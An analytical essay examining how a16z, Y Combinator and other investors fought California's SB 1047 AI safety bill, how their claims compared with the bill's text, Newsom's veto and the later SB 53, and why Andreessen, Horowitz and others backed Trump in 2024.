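a16z put its case to founders directly. On 19 June it published an edited podcast conversation with one of its partners, Anjney Midha. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, said that startups and investors felt "blindsided", called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and asked Californians to telephone their Assembly members. He wanted no liability at all for developers of models. Governments should pursue people who misuse AI, he said, and spend more on AI for defence, much as Andreessen had argued a year earlier. Another partner, Martin Casado, became one of the bill's most persistent critics.

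a16z also launched a website against the bill and published an open letter. In the letter, the firm warned of a "chilling effect" on investment and small businesses (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

Midha may well have been right that founders felt blindsided, since most do not follow state bills, but Wiener had published his outline nine months earlier. In his 1 July reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said he was still waiting for either firm to send a detailed proposal. He accused them of frightening founders with false claims and pointed out that the largest AI companies had already promised the White House they would do the testing his bill required.

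a16z (2024) answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm said it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies and rejected Wiener's description of it as a fearmonger. It offered no wording of its own, but it named particular clauses, and the August amendments changed several of them.

Four days later the industry's trade body, the National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), sent the Assembly a letter that was partly based on an outdated version of the bill. The NVCA objected to a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, a phrase that was no longer in the bill by June. It also described the Frontier Model Division as part of a department from which the committee had already moved it.

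The association also argued that Biden's executive order and the work of federal agencies made the state bill unnecessary. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was closely allied with a sponsor of SB 1047, had told Bloomberg that the bill was meant to write safety testing into law because a later president could rescind the order. Trump rescinded it less than four months after Newsom vetoed the bill.

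### Did the bill cover startups?

Wiener said startups had nothing to fear because the bill would cover only models costing more than $100 million. Midha replied that the computing threshold would soon catch small companies, since better algorithms would let a model match today's best with far fewer operations. But such a model would fall below the threshold, which suggests the bill would cover too few models. Cheaper computing would not have brought in small developers either. If the price of 10²⁶ operations fell to $50 million, a new model trained with that many would cost too little to be covered.

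Midha also asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The bill already counted only the cost of computing, which excluded salaries and data, but it was less clear whether failed runs counted. A startup near the limit would probably have needed a lawyer to find out.

In August 2024 a16z argued that even young startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence it cited startups that had raised more than that from investors, which doesn't show that they spent it on computing for a single model. It also said, wrongly, that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". The California Legislature's 3 July text, which was current when a16z wrote, placed the main duties on a "developer", and a company became one only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one above the threshold.

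a16z was right about fine-tuning, though. Wiener had said that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million, but the July text had no minimum cost for a fine-tuned model. At the price of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. The Frontier Model Division could also have lowered that threshold from 2027. The $10 million minimum in the August version dealt with this problem.

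Even so, very few startups could have crossed the fine-tuning threshold. A company would have had to fine-tune a covered model with more computing than OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. a16z said three existing models already exceeded the threshold, but it was counting the operations used for their initial training.

The bill would have reached a startup that grew into a rival of OpenAI, the kind of company a venture fund hopes to own. It could also have affected startups indirectly, because if a court ordered a developer to shut down a dangerous model, the businesses using that model would have lost it too. This would have hurt them, though most would have suffered a similar loss if the developer had withdrawn the model for any other reason.

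### Prison for founders

In its letter, Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The June and July versions of the bill required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied. Wiener correctly replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not be a crime.

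a16z made a more careful argument in August. It accepted that perjury had to be wilful, but it pointed out that officers would have to swear to estimates of the harm a model might cause and of the chance that safeguards would fail. An officer who left out an unlikely disaster might worry that a prosecutor would later call the omission deliberate. Lawyers would then advise companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less useful to the state. This is a reasonable criticism of using perjury for forecasts, even though a conviction for a bad forecast made in good faith was very unlikely.

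The final bill required a signed statement, but no longer under penalty of perjury. By then, Midha had told founders that no rational founder would "risk jail time".

Wiener wrongly told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version of the bill also let a court act against an imminent threat to public safety, before any harm had happened. That makes sense in a law meant to prevent disasters, but it gave the state more power than Wiener had described.

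### The "kill switch" and open-weight models

Y Combinator warned that the bill's shutdown and testing rules could amount to a ban on open-source AI. If a developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its model, it couldn't let people download the weights, because it would have no way to shut down the copies on their computers.

The 5 June version of SB 1047 limited the shutdown requirement to computers that the developer or a cluster operator controlled. It made an exception for models under open licences, but the exception was so badly worded that the Chamber of Commerce called it hard to interpret. A legislative committee rewrote the clause later that month, explaining that developers could build the shutdown into their hardware and that downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

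The rewritten bill was ambiguous about what a full shutdown covered. It defined one as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all "covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Wiener said that this plainly excluded models a developer no longer controlled. a16z read the definition as including them, because "controlled by a developer" came only after the derivatives.

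Wiener's reading was better because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, and a download is a copy. But a developer deciding whether to release a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars might not want to rely on that reading. In August lawmakers added explicit wording, and the final text covered only models and copies under the developer's control.

Open-weight developers had a better objection than the one about the kill switch, but it got much less attention. They would have had to give reasonable assurance that other people's modified versions of their models were safe as well, which the committee admitted might be impossible. A developer could be responsible for a model that somebody else had fine-tuned with nearly a third of the computing used to train the original, but far less fine-tuning might change how a model behaved. OpenAI said its models' behaviour began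 to change after 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from, which is about one part in 65 million of the 13 trillion used to train GPT-4, according to a leaked figure.

Midha compared holding developers responsible for modified models to blaming a carmaker for an accident after a driver has modified the car. The comparison is fair for changes nobody could expect, but people routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer can test for that before release. The August change to a standard of reasonable care made the duty more realistic, because a developer would no longer have had to assure anyone that every later version was safe. If testing showed that a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone, the developer probably could not have released the weights. Wiener's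 supporters wanted that result, but it would have been a real loss for investors who believed that open-weight models should spread without restrictions.

### Leaving California

Y Combinator said the bill would not cover companies outside California, giving those in the state a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. He may have intended that, but neither the July text nor the final one made doing business in the state a condition, as a16z pointed out.

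A court would probably still have applied the law to a company that offered its model to Californians. It is less clear whether California could have regulated the training of a model in Texas. a16z used this uncertainty to argue both that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce and that developers could avoid it by leaving the state. Lawyers often make alternative arguments, but these two are in tension because the more easily a company could escape the law by moving, the less the law would burden commerce elsewhere.

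To support its claim that companies would leave California, a16z noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. It added that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Companies may therefore refuse to sell in a strictly regulated market, but SB 1047 was much narrower than European law, and neither Apple nor Meta had moved its researchers. The job losses predated the bill. The NVCA argued more modestly that even a few departures could cost the state money, because California had a budget deficit and relied heavily on taxes on capital gains.

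### Fei-Fei Li and the academics

The campaign gained an academic ally in August, when Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", criticised the bill in Fortune. She argued that its kill-switch requirement would "devastate the open-source community". She did not mention that a16z had invested in her new AI company, which was already worth about $1 billion. *Lies and deception*, an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, accused a16z of spreading false claims that more reputable people then repeated.

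Members of Congress repeated these claims. Eight House Democrats from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom asking for a veto. They also wrongly said that companies would have to follow federal guidance, when the bill only told companies to consider it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, then cited both Li and the members' letter when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members in its own letter.

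This sequence shows that a disputed claim gained authority as one opponent after another repeated it, but not that a16z told Li what to write. She had her own reasons to defend open models, which university researchers depend on, and her company was too young to have trained anything near the threshold. Readers should still have known about the investment, because she wrote as an independent expert on a bill that her investor was trying to defeat.

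Other prominent scientists who opposed the bill also had ties to the industry. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng ran a fund that started AI companies. Hendrycks, who supported the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and critics said it could profit from the bill's audits. He gave up his stake, reportedly worth about $20 million. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, also supported the bill. The governor could therefore cite well-known experts whether he signed or vetoed it.

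### How much did the veto owe to investors?

The final bill passed the Assembly on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown since May, when only one member voted no, but the campaign did not come close to defeating the bill in either chamber. In a poll whose wording supporters and critics had both accepted, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The investors could now stop it only by persuading Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

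Venture investors who opposed SB 1047 had good access to Governor Gavin Newsom. a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's. Ron Conway was close to both Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) named Conway, Garry Tan and Marc Andreessen among the wealthy investors who fought the bill. On behalf of hundreds of venture firms and their companies, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) also asked Newsom on 12 September to veto it.

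Google, Meta and OpenAI joined investors in opposing the bill. Google warned that it would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (The Markup, 2024). In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta told lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open models startups rely on. OpenAI said that businesses might leave the state (Fortune, 2024). Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, although this covered dozens of other policies too (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024).

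Three of the largest AI companies opposed the bill, which weakens Midha's claim of regulatory capture. A rule can hurt small companies more than large ones even when the large ones dislike it, but this bill exempted nearly all small companies. Andreessen's 2023 essay had compared the companies he said would profit from AI regulation to bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, yet most of those companies opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was the main exception among the leading laboratories, along with Elon Musk's xAI.

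Democratic politicians also had their own reasons to oppose the bill. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, feared for the city's economy. SiliconANGLE (2024) judged that Newsom's veto was no surprise because he had long been an advocate of AI. It also reported that Lofgren personally lobbied state lawmakers. In her statement on the veto, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said that Congress should handle the issue. Her preference for federal rules was reasonable, but Congress was not close to passing any.

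In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. Hardly any investor had made this argument. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

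Newsom's objections partly resembled the investors'. Both called the computing threshold arbitrary and wanted rules about uses instead of models. But the investors had complained that the bill would cover small developers, while Newsom objected that it would leave them out. He did not repeat the claims about prison, the kill switch or companies leaving. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

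Newsom was right to criticize the threshold, since a model's size is a crude measure of its danger and better algorithms make it cruder each year. But a bill that covers the largest models does not prevent a later one from covering smaller models, and extending the duties to small developers would have angered investors far more. The threshold was therefore probably not his main reason for the veto. He began his veto message with the fact that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he returned to the danger of holding back innovation.

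a16z and Y Combinator probably did more than anyone else to turn a technical state bill into a national fight, and the arguments they spread gave Newsom political cover. No public evidence shows that they decided the outcome. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Pelosi might have been enough to persuade a governor who already liked the industry. Conway may have mattered more in private than a16z did in public, because he was an ally whose support Newsom had relied on.

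On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would help California develop "workable guardrails" (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). In December, Casado said he no longer wanted to drive the debate on AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*).

### SB 53, the bill that passed

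Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. He based much of it on a report that Newsom had commissioned from Li and other experts, so it is hard to see her simply as a spokesperson for a16z. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Its fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue limit exempts startups much more clearly than one based on the cost of a training run, because a company that has raised a lot of money but sells little stays below it.

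In SB 53, Wiener gave up most of what investors had attacked in SB 1047. The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement, compulsory independent audits, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and liability for catastrophic harm. The attorney general can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish or follow its safety plan. For a company with billions in revenue, bad publicity may be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

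These changes did not end the opposition. Before Newsom signed the bill, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* noted that the industry's complaints had shifted to match the new bill. After he signed it, a16z's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups. But he objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI and encouraged states to lead where Congress should. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, that June, so states could end up with different rules.

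In 2024 Hendrycks predicted that venture capitalists would probably oppose SB 1047 "irrespective of its content". The response to SB 53 partly supports him. a16z was less hostile to SB 53, the weaker law, which suggests that the details mattered. But its remaining objections would apply to almost any state law on frontier models, however few startups the law covered. In August 2024 a16z had already argued that such a law would interfere with interstate commerce, and by the time Newsom signed SB 53 the firm was funding Leading the Future to push for a single national rule.

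## Why did Andreessen, Horowitz and others back Trump in 2024?

a16z went into politics seven months before it chose a presidential candidate. Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, announced on 14 December 2023 that the firm would support candidates for the first time. He called its partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would judge politicians only on technology, and he picked out AI, crypto and biology as fields that bad regulation could ruin. Governments should make AI systems obey the law, he wrote, without regulating mathematics, computing power or research methods. Biden's executive order, with its computing threshold, was then six weeks old. Horowitz did not mention taxes.

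The following summer, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They gave six examples, in this order:

1. Regulators were using investigations, prosecutions and threats to cripple new industries such as blockchain.
2. Regulators were getting permission to do the same to AI.
3. Regulators were pressing banks to cut off startups and founders they disliked.
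4. Regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups.
5. Defence and intelligence agencies were favouring large established suppliers.
6. The government was proposing a tax on unrealized capital gains that would "absolutely kill" startups and venture capital.

They published this list on 5 July 2024 and promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party. On 16 July they endorsed Trump.

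Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on their own podcast, in a 90-minute episode comparing the two candidates' technology policies. It came out three days after a gunman tried to kill Trump and one day after Trump picked JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, as his running mate. Hetzner reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* that they gave three main reasons: Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, AI policy and crypto policy. Andreessen called the tax "the final straw". Horowitz based his choice only on technology and admitted that he was no expert on other areas of government, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

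Trump was an imperfect match for Andreessen and Horowitz even on technology. They wanted more high-skilled immigration, which he had restricted in his first term. Andreessen had cited immigration as one reason for preferring Clinton in 2016, but by 2024 other issues mattered more to him.

### Crypto, banks and mergers

Crypto came first on the July list, and a16z was objecting to actions the government had already taken. Under Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that most crypto tokens were securities, like shares, so the companies selling them had to register. The companies replied that the old rules did not fit and that the SEC refused to write new ones. In June 2023, the SEC sued Coinbase, a crypto exchange that a16z had backed. Andreessen was also angry about Wells notices, in which SEC staff warn a company that they plan to recommend suing it. A startup can lose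 its customers and investors after receiving one, long before a judge hears the case.

The complaint had some substance. Judges disagreed about which tokens were securities, so a founder could not easily know in advance whether a token would count as one. In May 2024 Biden vetoed a resolution that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto, although some Senate Democrats, including their leader Chuck Schumer, had voted for it. But the SEC also had good reason to be strict, because FTX, one of the largest exchanges, had collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Hetzner noted that neither man mentioned the collapse. Andreessen did acknowledge that a16z was one of the largest crypto investors in the world.

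Andreessen's complaint about banks is harder to judge. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that banks had "debanked" about 30 technology founders in four years, closing their accounts or refusing to open them. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him comparing this to Operation Choke Point, an Obama-era programme that discouraged banks from serving certain legal but risky businesses. He said the Biden administration had extended it to crypto founders and political opponents.

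Part of this was true. In December 2024, after a lawsuit backed by Coinbase, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation released letters from 2022 and 2023 in which it asked banks to pause or delay crypto business. The letters do not show that anyone ordered a bank to close a founder's personal account or chose targets because of their politics. Banks often drop customers on their own initiative when they think the legal risk outweighs the fees.

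When regulators block mergers, venture capital firms lose buyers for their startups. Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of purchases by the biggest technology companies. Some deals failed in these years, but not always because of her. Adobe's $20 billion bid for the design company Figma, in which a16z had invested, collapsed in December 2023 chiefly because of regulators in Britain and the European Union. Trump's ticket was not an obvious remedy either. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* pointed out that Vance had praised Khan's efforts against large technology companies.

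The complaint about defence contracts was older than Biden's presidency and did little to separate the two candidates.

### The AI order and the Republican platform

Andreessen said in the podcast that Biden's AI order would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large companies. The order only required reports, so this was a prediction about where it might lead. He said he had told the White House that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, could end in a ban on some kinds of mathematics. He found the reply chilling and later made it central to his account of the election.

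The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. It promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", without saying what rules, if any, that would involve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why some Silicon Valley investors are backing the Trump-Vance campaign*, the platform also pledged to end the "unAmerican Crypto crackdown". An investor who cared only about AI and crypto could find Trump's written position much closer to his own than the Democrats' was.

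### The tax on unrealized gains

Andreessen gave the tax the most weight in July, and his description left out a rule that changes the result. Under American law, people pay tax on a rise in the value of their shares only when they sell. If they die first, their heirs can usually treat the shares as bought at the price on the date of death, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain. A very rich person can therefore hold shares for life, borrow against them for living expenses, and pay little tax.

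Biden wanted to tax the unrealized gains of people with more than $100 million. The Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024) set out a minimum tax of 25% on their total income, including unrealized gains. The tax would have phased in between $100 million and $200 million of wealth. Taxpayers could have spread the first year's bill over nine annual payments and later bills over five. These payments would have counted towards the tax they owed when they sold their shares, and they could have claimed a refund if the shares lost value.

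The most important provision for founders covered "illiquid" taxpayers, those with less than 20% of their wealth in easily traded assets such as shares in public companies. They could choose to exclude private holdings from the minimum tax until they sold them. They would then pay a deferral charge of up to 10% of the gain, on top of the ordinary tax.

Suppose a founder owns a fifth of a startup that investors have just valued at $2.5 billion. Her shares cost her almost nothing and are now worth $500 million on paper. She also has $10 million in the bank.

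Without the illiquid rule, she would owe 25% of her $500 million gain, or $125 million. Spread over nine years, that is about $13.9 million a year, more than all the money she has. She would have to sell nearly 3% of her original stake every year, if she could find buyers, or borrow against it. Andreessen described this situation when he said founders would have to keep selling pieces of their companies to pay the tax.

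But only 2% of her wealth is easy to trade, so she qualifies as illiquid. If she makes the choice, she owes no minimum tax on her shares while the company stays private. If she later sold everything for $500 million, she would pay 23.8%, or $119 million, at 2024 rates and keep $381 million. The deferral charge could cost her another $50 million, leaving $331 million. If the company failed before she sold, she would have paid no tax on gains she never received.

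The claim that the tax would "absolutely kill" startups is therefore wrong for the typical founder. Andreessen asked why anyone would start a company instead of taking a well-paid job at Google. People making that choice usually worry that the company will fail, whereas the tax would affect only the few who succeed spectacularly. In the example, it reduces their prize by about 13%. Founders, like venture funds, accept a high chance of failure for a rare large win, so a smaller prize could discourage a few of them, but it would not come close to ending startups.

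Andreessen was closer to the truth about some founders of public companies. Once the founder's company went public, her shares would be easy to trade and the exception would no longer help her. She would have to start paying the $125 million even if she wanted to keep every share to stay in control. She could sell some shares on the stock market to raise the money, and she would have owed most of the tax later anyway. Founders who never meant to sell would lose the most.

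A successful venture capitalist might not qualify for the exception either. Suppose he has $300 million in public shares and $700 million in private companies, and $800 million of the total is unrealized gain. Because 30% of his wealth is easy to trade, he would have to count all his gains, including those in private companies. He would owe $200 million, or about $22 million a year for nine years, which he could afford by selling public shares.

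Andreessen also said that venture capital would be "just over". But the minimum tax would have applied to very rich individuals, not to the institutions that supply most of a venture fund's money. The industry might have lost some investment from rich families, but the institutions would have had no new reason to leave.

His better argument was that such taxes tend to spread. He expected the $100 million threshold to fall and the 25% rate to rise. Congress created a minimum tax in 1969 after learning that 155 high-income households had paid no income tax, and by 2017 its successor reached about five million taxpayers. The Biden proposal could have spread in the same way, but it first had to pass, and in March 2024 the accounting firm EY (2024) thought this unlikely in that Congress.

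By 2024, Biden had already put versions of the tax in his two previous budgets, including one that was public when Horowitz left taxes out of his December post. The election made the tax more urgent. Trump's 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, so the next president would have to negotiate a large tax bill, and a Democratic Congress might have included the tax in it. Some Democrats kept pursuing the idea after Biden left office, and in May 2025 Leger Fernandez (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from New Mexico, proposed a similar 25% minimum tax as a House amendment.

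Two other proposals in the same Treasury document would probably have cost venture capitalists more. One would have taxed large capital gains at the same rates as wages, which together with other increases would have brought the top rate to 44.6%. On the founder's $500 million, the tax would have been $223 million instead of $119 million, before any deferral charge. The other would have ended the lower rate that investment managers pay on their share of a fund's profits. Andreessen and Horowitz mentioned neither in their July list. A tax break for fund managers would have been hard to present as a defence of Little Tech, whereas a founder who owes millions and has no cash attracts sympathy.

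### What did officials tell Andreessen about AI startups?

After the election, Andreessen talked less about the tax and more about meetings he and Horowitz had in Washington in May 2024. He said Biden's officials had told them the government would let only a few large companies develop AI. This has become the best-known explanation for his endorsement.

Andreessen told Joe Rogan in November 2024 that his meetings with officials were the most alarming he had ever attended. He said the officials expected the government to completely control a small number of large companies and told him "don't even start startups". When Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen smiled and replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

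In December he gave a similar account to the journalist Bari Weiss. According to the quotes in MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said officials had told a16z that AI would belong to two or three big companies, which the government would control and protect from competition in a "government cocoon", and had warned the firm not to fund AI startups. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) adds that he described a young staff as "radicalized" and "out for blood". Weiss runs The Free Press, which disclosed that Andreessen and his wife were small early investors in it.

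Andreessen gave the third account in a January 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints a long passage. In this version, "very senior people in the White House" told him that the days when anyone could start a company and release code on the internet were over. When he asked how they could ban open-source AI, since it is only mathematics, they answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

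These accounts agree on the main point, that officials wanted two or three companies under government control. The remark about physics is the best-supported detail, because Andreessen had already repeated it in the July podcast, two months after the meetings, and said he was quoting it word for word. The remark also had some historical basis, since the United States made much of the science of nuclear weapons secret by law after the Second World War.

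The July podcast fits less well with the claim about startups. Discussing the danger of a cartel, Andreessen wondered whether the administration was acting from "ignorance" or "malevolence". If senior officials had told him in May that they planned to allow only two or three companies, he would already have known the answer. Perhaps he was only asking for effect. But it is odd that in July he gave more weight to a tax that Congress was unlikely to pass than to a plan that would have shut his firm out of AI.

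The May meetings can explain why Andreessen and Horowitz chose Trump, but not why they went into politics, because Horowitz had announced that decision five months earlier. Andreessen told Douthat that they realised they had to get involved when the administration threatened to treat AI as it had treated crypto. That threat must have come before Horowitz's announcement, and was most likely the executive order.

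Sam Altman, whose company would have been one of the two or three, denied the story when Weiss asked him about it later in December. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as saying "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing". He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies, and nobody had proposed anything like it. He doubted the administration was competent enough to organise it.

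Altman had an obvious interest in denying that the government planned to protect OpenAI from competition. But he had little reason to defend Biden's officials a month before they left office, and he was rude about them in the same interview. He was not at Andreessen's meetings, so he could not know what officials said there. His denial is evidence against a plan that the large companies had agreed to, but much weaker evidence against a careless or boastful remark by one official.

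Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, described the administration's approach very differently in a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein. He said officials had been laying a foundation for a technology that would arrive after Biden left office, and that they need to understand what they are doing before they act. Klein was frustrated by how little the administration had decided. Buchanan has his own reputation to protect, but his description is closer to what the administration did in public.

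In July 2024, the Commerce Department published the study of open-weight models that Biden had ordered. The study advised the government to monitor the models for risks rather than restrict them. By then, the Federal Trade Commission had spent months examining whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic harmed competition. Both actions would be strange for an administration that had already decided to ban open-source AI and shield the largest companies from rivals.

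a16z did not follow the advice that Andreessen says he received. It put money into Musk's xAI the same month and into several other young AI companies that autumn. That does not make the story false, since a firm that hoped to defeat the plan at the election might well have kept investing. It does suggest that the partners did not think the matter was "already finished", as Andreessen told Rogan the officials had put it.

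No document or named official has supported Andreessen's version. In March 2026 David Sacks, by then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, replied "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview, in a post that drew nearly 60 million views. According to MRC Free Speech America, he added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, though their later jobs are not evidence of what they said in May 2024.

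Andreessen may have mistaken a forecast for a plan. In 2024 many people in the industry expected that training a frontier model would soon cost billions of dollars and that only a few companies could afford it. If an official said this and added that the government would watch those companies closely, a startup investor could have thought the official was announcing a cartel. This is a guess, and it does not explain the remark about physics, but it seems more likely than a secret policy that left no trace or a story that Andreessen invented entirely.

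### The broken "Deal"

Andreessen's broadest explanation for switching sides begins in the 1990s. In a conversation recorded by the Hoover Institution after the election, he described an unwritten agreement between technologists and Democrats, which he calls "the Deal". Under it, a founder could start a company, create jobs, take the company public and get rich. He would later give the money to charity and be remembered in his obituary as an entrepreneur and philanthropist. In the meantime, the press admired him, presidents invited him to the White House, and the government supported him when he had trouble abroad.

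Andreessen says the Deal held until Obama's re-election in 2012 and began to break down in 2013. He was on Facebook's board and had invested early in Twitter, and he first noticed the change among young employees. He believes the Iraq war, the financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests had radicalised them at college. They wanted their companies to act against hate speech and misinformation. He took part in some of the early discussions about how to define these terms, and he thinks they led to political censorship.

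In this account, the break came about a decade before the AI order and the tax. The account also helps explain why Andreessen reacted so strongly to the order, since he already saw the control of AI as a continuation of the fight over social media. He told Weiss that censorship of AI would be "a million times more dangerous".

His votes do not follow the story exactly. He backed Romney in 2012, when by his account the Deal was still in force, and Clinton in 2016, three years after it had started to fail. He says he chose Clinton because Trump horrified him at the time, and that he needed about six years of reading to rebuild his view of politics. One of his guides was James Burnham, a former communist who argued in the 1940s that every society has a small ruling class, whatever its constitution. He answered "Both" when Weiss asked whether he was a turncoat or had left a corrupt old elite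 for a new one.

In *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, the economist Paul Krugman suggested that the Biden administration had merely tried to subject technology to normal oversight, like any other industry. He saw no betrayal in this, and suggested that tech leaders were outraged because they still thought of themselves as special.

Krugman's reading fits much of Andreessen's complaint. Securities law, merger control and taxes apply to other industries too, and founders were never exempt from them, even when the Deal was at its best. In 1998 the Clinton administration brought a major antitrust case against Microsoft, largely over its treatment of Netscape, Andreessen's company. In that case the government was helping a startup against a dominant rival, which is what he says he wants now.

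But Krugman's account leaves out the government's pressure on banks, which is not how it normally treats a legal industry. The account also barely covers the loss of standing, which Andreessen describes at least as vividly as any policy. Much of that loss came from journalists and his companies' own employees, so no president could have reversed it by changing a tax proposal or an executive order.

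Trump gave the investors his attention. Andreessen told Douthat that he and Horowitz could not get a meeting with Biden and saw only his staff. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* argues that access and power had always mattered more to them than AI. Access and policy are hard to separate for an investor who wants to change the rules, because a president who listens can also be persuaded later, on issues that have not yet come up.

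### The other backers

On the day of the podcast, Sacks posted a list of 17 prominent technology figures who supported Trump, with the message "Come on in, the water's warm". The list, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, included Andreessen, Horowitz, Musk, Thiel, Joe Lonsdale and two partners at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, Doug Leone and Shaun Maguire. Four of the 17 worked mainly in crypto: Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, and the investors Kyle Samani and Tushar Jain.

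The Los Angeles Times reported that many of these people welcomed Vance because they expected him to help remove rules on AI and crypto. In their own endorsements, though, most of them gave other reasons:

- Sacks endorsed Trump in June 2024 on four grounds: the economy, the war in Ukraine, the southern border and the criminal cases against Trump. AI was not among them, although he later became the official in charge of it.
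- Leone had broken with Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. When he returned in June 2024, he named immigration, the budget deficit and foreign policy.
- Maguire gave $300,000 shortly after a New York jury convicted Trump in May 2024. He wrote mainly about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and about what he saw as unfair prosecutions.
- Lonsdale had given to Republicans for years, so he had no switch to explain. He was among the donors to America PAC, a new group that spent money on getting Trump's supporters to vote.
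- Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive and Democratic donor who co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks, helped to host the June fundraiser in San Francisco. He is harder to place, but AI rules do not appear to have been his main concern.

Andreessen and Horowitz were unusual in putting technology policy first and making AI one of their main reasons for backing Trump. For the others, opposition to AI rules was at most one part of a wider turn to the right, or came later. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 two months later, said that donors like these were "looking at their own economic interests". That describes a16z fairly well, since its founders said openly that the future of their business was at stake, but it poorly describes the reasons Maguire and Leone gave.

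Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Horowitz was less consistent. Biden withdrew from the race five days after the podcast. Kamala Harris replaced him and kept the minimum tax on the very rich in her programme. If the tax threatened to end venture capital, Horowitz had as much reason to oppose her as to oppose Biden. But in October he announced a donation to Harris, an old friend.

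## How much of the venture industry moved?

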